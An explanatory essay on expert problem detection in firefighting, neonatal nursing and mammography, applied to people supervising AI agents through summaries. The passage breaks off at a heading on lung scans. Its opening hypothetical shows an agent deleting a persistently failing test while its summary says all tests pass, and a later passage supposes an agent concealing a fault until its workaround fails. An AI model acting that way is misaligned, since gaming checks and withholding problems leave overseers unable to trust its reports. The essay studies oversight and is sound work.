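# How Experts Notice That Something Is Wrong, and Whether People Can Still Do It When They Supervise AI Through Summaries

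## How experts recognise trouble, and what can stand between them and the signal

Experienced people in dangerous or complicated work often notice that something is wrong before they can say what it is. Since the 1980s psychologists have studied this ability in firefighters, nurses, military officers and others, many of whom had the fire or the patient directly in front of them. Supervisors now increasingly judge a machine's description of what is going on instead of observing it directly.

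AI agents, the newest case, are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a program and an hour later reads in a summary that the agent found the fault and changed two files, and that all the tests now pass. All of this is true, but the summary leaves out that at step 140 of 212 the agent deleted the one test that kept failing. An engineer who had watched the steps might have paused at the deletion, or at a vaguer sign, such as a long run of failures on one test that suddenly ended, but the summary includes neither. The full transcript is the raw signal, the least processed information a supervisor could look at. The summary is a mediated signal, which a machine has selected, combined, interpreted or condensed before a person sees it.

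The engineer needs a summary because nobody has time to read 212 steps for every task, and some of the steps may be beyond the engineer's own skill. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for people to check unaided. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, though volume alone can also make work impractical to check. The paper also reports an early experiment in which people consulted an unreliable chatbot while answering exam-style questions and questions about long texts they had little time to read. They did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they did by themselves.

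### Firefighters who did not make decisions

In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein set out to learn how fire officers decide what to do when they have only seconds. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), the fire chief in his first interview told him that he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol.

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, analysed 32 incidents from interviews with 26 fire officers, who had 23 years' experience on average. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have done more than one thing. In 127 of these, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and responded in the usual way. Officers deliberately compared options in 18, although the researchers had expected to find them weighing two options against each other.

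Eight of those 18 came from a single fire at an oil pumping station, which took a week to contain. The local crews had never seen a fire like it. The chiefs argued over what to try, spent the third day only planning, and eventually brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what was needed. Without a familiar type of fire to match it to, even experienced officers had to work out what to do as novices would.

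These interviews led to the recognition-primed decision model, which Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993) set out more fully in *Decision Making in Action*. In the model, an officer arrives at a scene and recognises it as a familiar type. The officer then knows which goals are realistic, which cues deserve attention, what to expect next and which action usually works. (A cue is any feature of a situation that a person uses, knowingly or not, to judge what is going on.) If there is time, the officer imagines carrying out the action. If it works, the officer orders it. If it nearly works, the officer adjusts it, and if it fails, the officer considers the next most typical action. The officer takes the first option that is good enough and doesn't search for the best one.

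The expectations also help the officer check the recognition itself. If something happens that doesn't fit the type, the officer has reason to think the situation is of another type, and looks again. One commander arrived at a four-storey apartment building, saw no smoke at the front, and found a fire climbing a laundry chute from the basement. He took it for a new fire in a vertical shaft and sent crews upstairs to spray it from above. They reported that it had already got past them. Back at the front, he saw smoke coming from under the eaves, pictured the fire spreading along the top corridor, and switched from attacking the fire to search and rescue. The front stairway, which had not mattered to him until then, was now the main way out. His frame had changed. A frame is the explanation a person uses to understand a situation, and it determines what they notice.

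Experts sometimes notice trouble because something they expected doesn't happen. At a plastics factory, a fire officer had his hoses on what he thought was the heart of the fire. If he had been right, the smoke would have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was burning somewhere further inside.

Another officer, a captain, told the researchers about a house fire ten years earlier. His crew was on the ground floor, spraying the flames they could see in the next room, but the water was having no effect. The room was unusually hot and unusually quiet. He had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The real fire had been in the basement. The captain credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues thought he had reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which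 go together in an ordinary house fire.

This story needs a little care, because the report on the fireground study contains two versions of it. In one, the whole crew gets out less than a minute before the collapse. In the other, the captain stays behind to look for a man he believes is missing, and jumps out of a window as the floor of the adjoining room gives way. More importantly, only three of the 156 decision points involved a mismatch of this kind. The firefighters gave fewer examples of this step than of any other in the model, though it matters most for noticing trouble.

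### Getting at what experts notice

A captain who is asked why he left the building will say "sixth sense", so Klein's group developed an interview procedure called the critical decision method. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes it in detail. The interviewer and the expert choose an incident, usually recent, that was out of the ordinary and in which someone less experienced might well have failed. Routine cases reveal little because the skill in them has become automatic, and nobody is an expert in wholly novel cases.

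The expert first tells the whole story with as few interruptions as possible. The expert and interviewer then lay the events out on a timeline, often with a map. The interviewer goes back through it point by point, asking what information the expert had at each moment, what would have happened if the expert had not acted, and where a novice would have gone wrong. In the fireground study, the interviews generally took two hours, and coding each incident took another three to seven. Klein and his co-workers avoided simply asking "why", because people readily invent reasons for what they did. Instead, they asked officers to recreate what they had been seeing, hearing and thinking. Even so, Klein and MacGregor found cues particularly hard to recover for the decisions of most interest, those that rested on recognition.

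*Accomplishments of Naturalistic Decision Making Research and Applications to Emerging Defense Challenges* (Hoffman, 2015) lists uses of the method from military command to neonatal intensive care, where researchers used it to learn which early signs of infection nurses recognise. The method also helped start the field of naturalistic decision-making, which studies how experienced people decide in real work, under time pressure and uncertainty.

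Such interviews have limits as evidence. The fireground researchers did not formally check whether two people would code the same decision in the same way, and they offered their data as a source of hypotheses, not as firm proof. In *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*, a review of Klein's later book on the subject, Collins (2019) also objects that showing experts beat completely lost novices is not a very demanding test. Collins suggests that a simple statistical rule, or a person with basic training, would be a harder comparison.

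Collins also cites Klein's finding that, in a sample of 25 decisions that turned out badly, 16 were due to inexperience. The next most common cause was missing information, and the third was that people noticed a problem but explained it away. An anomaly is an event or pattern that departs from what an informed observer expects. It does not overturn a frame by itself, because a person with enough imagination can usually make it fit.

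### When a hunch deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, which made him a natural opponent for Klein. The two spent several years trying to establish where they disagreed, and they report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed on most points. Both accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, where a cue calls up a memory that supplies the answer.

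Two conditions follow from this. The environment must offer valid cues, which means stable relations between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person also needs enough opportunity to learn those relations, through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building very likely gives signs before it collapses, and fire officers see many burning buildings. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition, and highly educated experts do no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Cues can be valid without making the outcome certain, as in poker, where good players still lose hands.

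Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He tested each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his hunches come true.

Kahneman and Klein both reject confidence as a way to judge an intuition. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and formed a strong sense of how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt certain about them. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how coherent the information is, and much less on its quality, so flimsy and repetitive evidence can make people very confident. That ought to worry anyone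 who works from well-written summaries, because they present information coherently.

Experts are also often good at only some parts of their job. Auditors can be expert on accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Likewise, an engineer who quickly spots bad code may have no particular skill at noticing that an agent has gamed its tests.

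Kahneman and Klein argue that experts can be good at detecting when a situation breaks a pattern, but that people, including experts, are bad at telling which of their own intuitions are sound. So a feeling that something is off is a decent reason to look again or, for the captain in a burning house, to leave. The strength of that feeling, though, is a poor guide to how likely it is to be right.

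### Hits, false alarms and where to draw the line

Another gap in interviews about critical incidents is that they mostly collect cases where a hunch proved right. An officer who once pulled a crew out of a house that didn't collapse probably has no story to tell about it. Judging a hunch, or a method of supervision, requires counting the false alarms too, and signal detection theory provides the terms for doing so.

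Suppose a reviewer goes through 1,100 agent runs, 100 with a real problem and 1,000 clean. The reviewer marks 84 of the bad runs (hits, a rate of 84%) and 160 of the clean ones (false alarms, a rate of 16%). The reviewer's manager then complains about the wasted checking. In the next 1,100 runs, with the same mix, the reviewer marks only those that look very suspicious, and gets 50 hits and 23 false alarms.

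The reviewer has become no worse at telling bad runs from clean ones. What has moved is the response criterion, the amount of suspicion a person requires before raising the alarm. The ability to tell the two kinds apart is sensitivity, and the usual measure of it is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. (The formula assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for bad runs and for clean ones.) The first round gives roughly 1 − (−1) = 2. The second gives 0 − (−2) = 2. A colleague who scored 84 hits with only 23 false alarms would get 1 − (−2) = 3, and really would be seeing more.

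This matters when someone claims that a new tool helps people catch more problems, because a higher hit rate could mean either that their judgment has improved or only that they raise alarms more readily. False alarms also make up a larger share of all alarms when problems are rare. With only 10 bad runs among the 1,000 clean ones, the reviewer's first criterion would produce about 8 hits and the same 160 false alarms, so about 19 in 20 alarms would be false.

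### What a machine in the middle can remove

The captain in the burning house already had a small barrier between himself and the signal, his mask. He usually left its ear flaps open, and he could feel the intense heat and notice the quiet. If he had instead commanded from the street through a machine, the machine could have come between him and the fire in several ways, each with a counterpart in the supervision of AI agents.

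| The machine... | The captain in the street gets | The supervisor of an AI agent gets | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| selects | a heat reading, without sound | the ten steps that looked most suspicious | whatever nobody thought to pass on |
| combines | one danger score | one risk score for the whole run | disagreement between the sources |
| interprets | the label "fire in back room" | the label "routine bug fix" | rival explanations |
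| summarises | "crew applying water, room hot" | a paragraph on what the agent did | order, timing, hesitation, details that seemed minor |
| recommends | "continue the attack" | "approve the change" | the occasion to size things up at all |

Real systems mix these. A summary, for example, always selects and usually interprets too. Each loses something different, and combining is perhaps the most dangerous of the five. No single reading in that house had to be alarming, since house fires are hot and water sometimes takes a while to work. The captain's cue was the relation between heat, noise and water, and a score that adds them together loses that relation even when every measurement is accurate. Selection is especially likely to miss absences. A filter that passes on notable events won't report that white smoke never appeared, or that an agent never ran a test, unless its designer anticipated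 that absence.

A machine can still be worth putting between the expert and the signal. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgments with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the two did equally well in 65, and the clinicians did better in 8. Rules do better where cues are weak, because they apply those cues more consistently than people do. They also do better in environments so predictable that people make almost no errors except through lapses of attention. Kahneman and Klein still want a person to monitor the rule, but they concede that this is hard to arrange, because people become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge.

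Klein and colleagues, who studied fireground commanders, predicted in 1988 that people under time pressure would ignore aids that offer options or make worse decisions with them, but would make better decisions with aids that help them understand the situation. They had not tested either prediction, and they were thinking of commanders who had less than a minute to act. A person reviewing an AI agent's work may have a whole afternoon, but may also have four hundred more runs to review.

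## Neonatal nurses who saw infection before the tests did

The fireground study contained too few cases of officers noticing a mismatch to support a theory of noticing. Nurses in neonatal intensive care are a better source of evidence, because their patients can't tell anyone how they feel and much of the job is watching for the first small change for the worse.

In the late 1980s, Beth Crandall and her co-workers at Klein's research company interviewed 19 neonatal nurses, and Crandall and Getchell-Reiter published an account of the work in 1993. Kahneman and Klein report that the nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive but couldn't at first describe how. The interviewers used the critical decision method to take the nurses back through particular incidents.

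### One infant and two nurses

*Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) retells one of these incidents from the viewpoint of an experienced nurse who was supervising a trainee. The trainee was nearing the end of her orientation and doing most of the care herself. Late in the shift, the experienced nurse walked past an incubator, and the baby in it caught her eye. His colour was off, his skin was mottled and his belly was slightly rounded. She looked at his chart and saw that his temperature was unstable. His heel was still bleeding several minutes after it had been pricked for a blood sample. She asked the trainee how he was doing, and the trainee said he seemed kind of sleepy.

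The instructor fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics immediately and ordered cultures. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

When the two nurses talked it over later, it turned out that the trainee had noticed the baby's temperature fall at each of four readings and had turned up the heat in the incubator. That is a sensible response to a baby getting cold, but she hadn't connected the falling temperature with the baby's sleepiness or the heel that wouldn't stop bleeding. If she turned up the heat before the last reading, the further drop was itself a warning, because a baby who is merely cold should warm up.

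The instructor suspected something was wrong at a glance, before she had gone through the individual signs. She then looked harder, and what she found fitted her suspicion.

### A normal test result that was wrong

Another nurse took over care of a large newborn who had spent almost two hours with her mother, an hour longer than usual. The baby was pale and sweating a little, and her hand or foot shook when she cried or moved. Large babies are prone to low blood sugar, and she looked as if she had it. But the test strip read between 45 and 90, and only a reading below 45 called for a laboratory test.

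The nurse didn't believe the strip's reading. She repeated the test several times, wondering whether the strips had stopped working or whether she had made a mistake, such as rinsing the blood off with hot water instead of cold. Eventually someone from the laboratory came to the unit on another errand, and the nurse asked for a laboratory test, which gave a result of 25.

The rule about readings below 45 made the strip more dangerous than an ordinary bad instrument, because nobody had a reason to order the test that would have revealed the error as long as the strip read too high. The better measurement happened because a stubborn nurse met a technician who was passing by.

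She had also explained away evidence against her own view, as people who miss problems often do. In her favour, she had specific ideas about how the strip might fail, and she looked for a different kind of measurement. A nurse who insisted just as stubbornly that a healthy baby was ill would have wasted a laboratory test.

### What the textbooks left out

According to Kahneman and Klein, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's interviews identified many cues and patterns, including some that no nursing or medical publication had described. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so general medical knowledge could mislead a nurse. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and turned them into a training programme for newcomers.

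For *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (1995), Militello interviewed 19 nurses at three hospitals about necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of the bowel and kills 20 to 40% of the infants who get it. Textbooks of the time often listed its signs without separating early ones from late ones, and most concentrated on the abdomen. The nurses also watched the rest of the baby, including colour, activity, pauses in breathing and what they called the look of the baby.

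Nearly every early sign can have a harmless cause, and most infants on the unit show some of them at some point. So when an experienced nurse saw something out of range, she searched the chart for another cause and judged the sign against what was normal for that baby. If she saw one or two early gut signs, such as a swelling belly or hidden blood in the stool, she became suspicious and looked for more. If she saw two or more along with signs of infection, she usually told a doctor or the charge nurse so that they could stop the feeds. If the belly was hard or discoloured, or if there was visible blood, she called the doctor at once.

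Militello also asked about mistakes, which most collections of incidents leave out. After each nurse described a case in which a hunch was right, the interviewer asked for one in which a hunch was wrong and one in which the nurse had missed the disease or mistaken it for something else. Two people independently coded a sample of the material. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored about 0.81 on cues but only about 0.50 on the nurses' actions. This is better evidence than the fireground study had, but it still doesn't give a rate of hits or false alarms.

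The 14 senior nurses, who averaged ten years in neonatal intensive care, assessed infants in much the same way as five nurses who averaged two years. Militello was surprised, and suggested that two years may be enough to learn the job. Five nurses are too few to settle this, but the contrast between the instructor and her trainee may reflect what nurses learn in their first months more than what they learn over the next decade.

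The cues seem to be teachable. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, describes a course in sepsis recognition for paediatricians that used simulated cases built from incidents experts had recounted. She reports that the course improved both recognition and patient outcomes. This suggests that the cues are more than explanations experts made up afterwards, although practice in a simulator might help whatever the content.

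### From the infection to the person who notices it

Klein and colleagues describe a chain that can break at several points. A fault is an event that threatens the outcome people want, in this case the infection. Nobody perceives a fault directly. It produces symptoms, such as mottled skin, and a sensor, such as a nurse's eye or a thermometer, registers them. Someone then has to attend to what the sensor registers and realise what it could mean. With the blood-sugar strip, the chain broke at the sensor. The trainee had a working thermometer and correct readings, so the failure came later, in attending to the readings or realising what they could mean.

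Some symptoms are hard to notice however good the sensor is. They may build up slowly, each may look harmless by itself, or the symptom can be something that fails to happen. During the 1991 Gulf War, an American naval commander received a report that Iraqi forces had fired a missile in his direction, and he prepared his crew to defend the ship. Then he noticed that no other ships nearby were sending messages about a missile, and he correctly concluded that the report was probably false.

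Sensors can fail their users in several ways, which Klein and colleagues illustrate from different trades.

| Property of the sensor | How trouble can stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Coverage and placement | A chemical plant has no temperature probe at a key point in the process |
| Sensitivity (here, what it can register, not d′) | A probe that stops at 150°F can't show that the true temperature is 500°F |
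| Update rate | Readings come too seldom for anyone to judge which way things are going |
| Cost of use | A surgeon would have to interrupt the operation to run a check |
| Credibility | Staff dismiss a gauge that has malfunctioned before, even when it is right |
| Background | Many other readings are changing too, so the symptom doesn't stand out |

Even when the measurements are good, a colleague or an automated system may detect the early signs of a problem and not report them. A problem that developed slowly then seems to everyone else like a sudden emergency. An AI agent that works around a fault and mentions it only when the workaround fails would put its supervisor in the same position.

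### Why small signs may not add up

In 1986 the management researcher D. A. Cowan proposed that people recognise a problem when enough discrepancies have accumulated between what they observe and what they want. One can write the idea as

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ > T,

where each d is the size of one discrepancy and T is the threshold at which a person takes notice. Cowan did not base the model on observed cases.

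Klein and colleagues object that discrepancies are not simply there to be added up. The trainee had an explanation and a remedy for the falling temperature, so each of the four readings contributed almost nothing, and their total was still very small. They also think the important gap is between what people observe and what they expect, rather than what they desire. A baby in intensive care is always far from the desired state, so a nurse who reacted to that gap would raise the alarm constantly.

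Their alternative is the data/frame model. People use data to construct a frame, and the frame determines what they count as data and what they look for next. They can then elaborate the frame, question it, compare it with a rival, replace it, or preserve it by explaining away whatever doesn't fit. Noticing a problem means starting to question the frame. The trainee treated the temperatures as data about a cold baby, but the instructor had a frame for sepsis and treated the same temperatures as data about a sick one.

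Some signs of trouble are obvious to anyone. In a naval exercise, a commander expected a raid of about 40 aircraft. When six appeared, he took them for the leading group and sent fighters to meet them. Then radar showed more than 30 others coming from another direction, and he realized that the six had been a decoy. Klein and colleagues are more interested in signs that only someone already prepared to see trouble will notice.

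This seems circular, since a nurse would have to suspect sepsis to see the cue that makes her suspect it. They answer that in subtle cases, seeing the cue and suspecting sepsis are a single act. For the instructor, seeing the skin as mottled in that way meant realising that the baby might be in trouble, with no separate step of working out its significance. This fits how experts describe the experience, but it is hard to test, because an observer can usually tell that a nurse has changed her frame only from her noticing the cue.

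The two accounts make different predictions about what happens when small discrepancies pile up. Cowan expects each one to bring a person closer to noticing that something is wrong. Klein and colleagues expect someone who has explained away several minor anomalies to be more committed to the mistaken frame, and less moved by conclusive evidence, until they suddenly abandon the frame.

They say that none of their cases fitted a pattern of accumulating discrepancies. But they mostly chose incidents with subtle cues, so their sample is weak evidence of how often accumulation happens elsewhere. One of their cases also looks rather like accumulation. A nurse saw fine tremors on one side of a very premature baby and told the charge nurse that she thought he was having seizures. The doctors disagreed. The next night the tremors were stronger, and his oxygen level dropped with each one. He also seemed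 to be sucking, which would be reassuring in an older baby but is abnormal at 25 weeks. On the third night she persuaded a physician to order tests, which revealed a severe bleed. She may have recognized the problem on the first night, though, and needed the later evidence to convince the doctors.

Gregg (2015), in *Nurses' Problem Detection of Infection Risk*, tested this in an experiment. Nurses read case studies containing no, one or three risk factors for a hospital-acquired infection, with or without time pressure. Without time pressure, one risk factor was enough for them to suspect a problem. Under time pressure they detected problems less well, and additional risk factors helped. Both accounts may therefore be right, under different conditions. However, the nurses read about the risk factors in a prepared case and did not have to notice them on a busy ward.

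### Experience, alertness and explaining away

Expertise, stance and the management of attention had the most influence on whether people in the incidents noticed a subtle problem. Expertise involves more than seeing small differences. Klein and colleagues think the trainee could probably have told normal skin from mottled skin, but she lacked a sense of which changes go together and what should happen next if the baby really was just cold.

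Stance is a person's general orientation to a situation, and it ranges from denial that anything could go wrong to hysteria over every small change. The instructor had seen enough babies deteriorate that she was looking for signs of trouble as she walked past, while the trainee was monitoring and recording. In half of the neonatal incidents, the nurse was already on the alert. Stance affects what people notice, because they can look straight at something and fail to see it if they don't expect it or are busy with something else.

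Expertise can also make a problem harder to notice. In studies of nuclear plants and steel mills, Véronique De Keyser and David Woods found operators who kept an explanation after the evidence contradicted it, which is called fixation. The explanation had usually been correct, or at least plausible, when they formed it. The people who found the problem were often newcomers who had arrived after the later evidence came in and had no earlier explanation to defend. Klein and colleagues suspect that fixation may be more common among experts, who know more ways to account for an inconvenient reading.

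The nurse who distrusted the strip shows why a rule against explaining things away wouldn't work. Readings are sometimes wrong, and someone who believed every one would be useless on a ward. Taking a second kind of measurement, or asking someone who has not heard the first explanation, is a better safeguard than telling people to be open-minded.

### An untested prediction about computers

Klein and colleagues hypothesize that people who receive a computer's assessment will detect the early signs of a problem more slowly than people who have to assess the situation themselves. They did not test this but suggest it for future research, and they mention two earlier experiments in which the form of a machine's advice affected how well people caught difficulties.

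The hypothesis follows from the rest of their account. A nurse who builds her own picture of a baby has to form expectations, which let her notice when something fails to happen. If she instead reads "stable, mild temperature drop, incubator adjusted," she gets a frame without doing the work that would have produced those expectations. She may also be more relaxed, like someone checking a finished job.

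The trainee, however, is a counterexample. She built her own picture from the raw signal, and it was wrong. A screen that plotted the four temperatures and suggested infection might have given her the frame she was missing. Militello recommended part of this in 1995, proposing that electronic charts graph changes over time and highlight values outside the expected range. Such a chart directs attention to the data but leaves the nurse to interpret them, so it is not an appraisal. The hypothesis also covers only how quickly people spot early signs, and a person could become somewhat slower at that and still make fewer mistakes overall.

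The incidents are weak evidence. Klein and colleagues searched a collection of more than 1,000 incidents from earlier projects and added fewer than ten from new interviews with wildland firefighters and surgeons. They chose cases that helped explain how people notice problems, and did not count how often anything occurred. They warn that memory distorts such accounts, and they treat the accounts as a source of hypotheses. The instructor already knew that the baby had sepsis when she described his colour to the interviewer, and nobody recorded the babies who looked slightly mottled but were fine.

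### Nurses' worry as a predictor

A fairer test is to record a nurse's worry first and then see what happens to the patient. Many hospitals have a rapid response system that lets staff call an emergency team to a deteriorating patient. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed research on what makes nurses worried, partly to support making worry itself a reason to call the team. They hold that nurses often recognise deterioration through intuition rather than routine measurement of vital signs. But a list of what triggers worry does not show how often the worry is justified.

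In *Data vs Intuition*, Edelson, Carey and colleagues found that nurses' judgement predicted deterioration less well than two early warning scores, eCART and MEWS. They compared the methods by area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a method ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.78 for eCART, 0.72 for MEWS and 0.56 for the nurses' judgement, which was recorded as a label with only two values. Adding that label to either score made the score slightly worse.

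For a label of this kind,

AUC = (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2,

so 0.56 means that the nurses marked patients who went on to deteriorate only 12 percentage points more often than the others. Part of the weakness could lie in the format. Suppose nurses could rank patients exactly as well as eCART, but marked one only when they were very worried, which happened with 2% of the patients who stayed well. If their worry followed the usual bell curves, they would mark about 17% of those who deteriorated, and the label would score only about 0.57. That is an illustration and not a defence of the result, since the label also failed to improve the scores when the researchers combined them. Edelson and colleagues suggest studying graded measures of intuition next.

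### A warning score built from nurses' charting

Nurses leave signs of their concern without explicitly labelling it. Worried nurses change how they measure a patient, according to CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients*. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) reports that they also write comments in the electronic record, though other staff rarely look at them. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front, but the electronic version offered nothing as conspicuous.

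Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University led the development of CONCERN, a system meant to recover this signal. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes it as a machine-learning model that produces a risk score every hour from patterns in nurses' records, including how often and when they assess a patient. Peter Liu notes in a commentary for JournalFeed that doctors and nurses see the score as green, yellow or red. An earlier model from the same group classified deterioration using only the times when staff entered vital signs, comments, orders and notes.

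The group then ran a year-long randomised trial, published in 2025. It covered about 60,000 admissions to 74 units in two health systems. The researchers randomised whole units, not individual patients, to CONCERN or usual care. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the patient died in hospital in 0.55% of admissions with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Earlier warning systems based on physiological measurements had produced mixed results.

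Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* reports a 35.6% reduction in the risk of death at any given moment of a stay. The raw percentage of patients who died fell by 42%. Hospital stays were 11.2% shorter and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower, but unanticipated transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%.

Extra transfers may mean that doctors moved sick patients to intensive care in time, or that they moved some who didn't need it. Among 1,013 unanticipated transfers, patients from CONCERN units were less likely to die. That comparison is limited, because sending less seriously ill people to intensive care would lower the death rate among transferred patients even if it helped nobody. In another analysis, patients who later developed sepsis did better when they reached intensive care soon after their score changed, but it covered only 54 people and the researchers devised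 it after the trial. The overall death rate is much stronger evidence because it includes everyone on the units, transferred or not.

It is less certain how well the system will work elsewhere. A study using records from 208 American hospitals found that charting patterns predicted deterioration there too. Columbia University calls the study an independent validation, but Rossetti and another project leader co-wrote it. The study also tested only prediction, not whether fewer patients die. Nurses' charting varies between types of hospital, so the same number of checks may reflect concern in one hospital and routine in another. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, have since explored combining nurses' charting patterns with clinical values.

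The trial doesn't settle whether a computer's appraisal makes people slower to notice trouble, because nurses on the CONCERN units were still at the bedside, forming their own impressions of their patients. The score conveyed some of their concern to colleagues who might otherwise have missed it, but left out most of what the nurses saw. A doctor who sees a patient's score turn red learns that someone may be worried, but has to ask the nurse or see the patient to find out about the mottled skin.

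The arrangement depends on nurses watching as closely as they did before the score existed. If a nurse skipped a check because the mark was green, the record would contain one fewer sign of concern, and the next score would be more likely to stay green.

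## Radiologists who sense an abnormal mammogram in half a second

Collections of nurses' hunches mostly leave out the babies who looked ill but were fine. Studies of radiologists can count false alarms as well as hits, because researchers can show the same mammogram (a breast X-ray) to many radiologists, control how long they look, and learn from biopsies and later screening which women had cancer.

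Radiologists sometimes report that an image looks "bad" the moment it appears, before they have found anything in particular. Psychologists call this first overall impression the gist of an image. People also get the gist of ordinary scenes, and can tell a photograph of a city from one of the countryside before they pick out any single object.

### Half a second per image

Evans, Haygood and colleagues describe four experiments in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*. The 49 participants were radiologists who specialised in breast imaging and had read an average of more than 7,000 cases each in the previous year. The images came from 120 cases, half of them with cancer. The researchers left out obvious cancers and kept subtle masses and distortions, including some in mammograms that a radiologist had originally passed as normal.

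Each image appeared for half a second, long enough for perhaps two glances, and then a blank outline of the breast replaced it. The radiologist clicked on the most likely place for an abnormality, even if the case had seemed normal, and rated the case on a scale from clearly abnormal to clearly normal.

When they saw one breast at a time, the radiologists distinguished breasts with cancer from normal ones with a d′ of 1.16. At that level, a radiologist with equal rates of misses and false alarms would mark about 72% of the breasts with cancer and 28% of the normal ones as abnormal. This is well above chance but far too inaccurate for screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. A radiologist who relied on the glimpse alone would call back about 280 of every 1,000 women to find two or three cancers.

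When radiologists tried to click on the abnormality, they did no better than guessing. In the experiment that showed both breasts of the same woman, 21% of clicks landed on the abnormal region, which took up 18% of the area on average. Radiologists who felt more confident that a case was abnormal were no better at locating the abnormality.

### The breast without the cancer

The researchers also showed the radiologists mammograms of the opposite breast of women with cancer, which had no visible abnormality. The radiologists could still tell these mammograms from those of healthy women, with a d′ of 0.59. They can't have been reacting to the tumour, because it wasn't in the image.

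They can't have relied on a difference between the left and right breasts either, since they saw only one. Breast density is harder to rule out. Dense tissue is a known risk factor for cancer, and a rule based on density alone would have done about as well on the opposite breast as the radiologists did. But when two other radiologists rated the density of every image, their ratings barely correlated with the abnormality ratings. Evans and colleagues concede that a larger experiment might find a link.

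The signal seems to lie in fine texture. When the researchers blurred the mammograms, d′ fell from 1.06 to 0.26. When they removed the coarse structure and kept only the fine detail, it stayed at 0.97. In the last experiment they cut out small patches, each about an eighth of a breast. Patches without a lesion gave a d′ of 0.33 if they came from the breast with cancer and 0.40 if they came from the other one. If eight such patches carried independent information, a person who used all of them would reach

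d′(whole breast) = √8 × d′(patch),

or between 0.9 and 1.1. The whole opposite breast gave only 0.59, so the patches probably repeat much of the same information.

The blurring result suggests a risk in giving experts a simplified version of what they normally see. A blurred mammogram still shows the shape of the breast and its larger structures, which many people would choose to keep when simplifying the image. But blurring removes most of what the radiologists were using in that half second, and they couldn't have told a designer to keep it because they didn't know what it was.

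### Practice, and cancers that come later

People without training can't do this. *Finding cancer in mammograms* describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists reached a d′ of about 0.7 after a quarter of a second and about 1 after two seconds, while novices did no better than chance. How much practice it takes is less clear. Collins's complaint about the firefighter research also applies here, because beating complete novices is easy and the researchers did not test general radiologists who read fewer mammograms. They suggest building the signal into radiologists' training.

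If healthy tissue has the texture when the other breast has cancer, it might also have it before any tumour is visible. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues showed 23 radiologists old mammograms that had passed as normal, from women whose cancer was found at a later screening (*Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, 2018). The radiologists detected an abnormal gist in these too. Evans, Kulpan and Wolfe report the same result for mammograms taken three years before anyone could point to a lesion (*Detecting the “gist” of breast cancer in mammograms*, 2019).

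The signal is faint, though. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, confirmed that radiologists did better than chance and better than untrained observers, but found that unlimited viewing time did not consistently improve their performance. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, tried to strengthen the signal by filtering out coarse structure at four settings. Two settings helped the 34 radiologists with mammograms taken years before a lesion appeared. But a setting between those two made their overall performance worse, so the result needs repeating before anyone builds on it.

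The signal is faint, but *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* reports that it adds information to what radiologists find by inspecting the image in detail and to what machines find. Its likeliest use is as a risk factor. A woman whose mammogram looks "bad" but shows no lesion might have her next one sooner, or a radiologist might take a doubtful spot on it more seriously.

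### A gorilla in a lung scan

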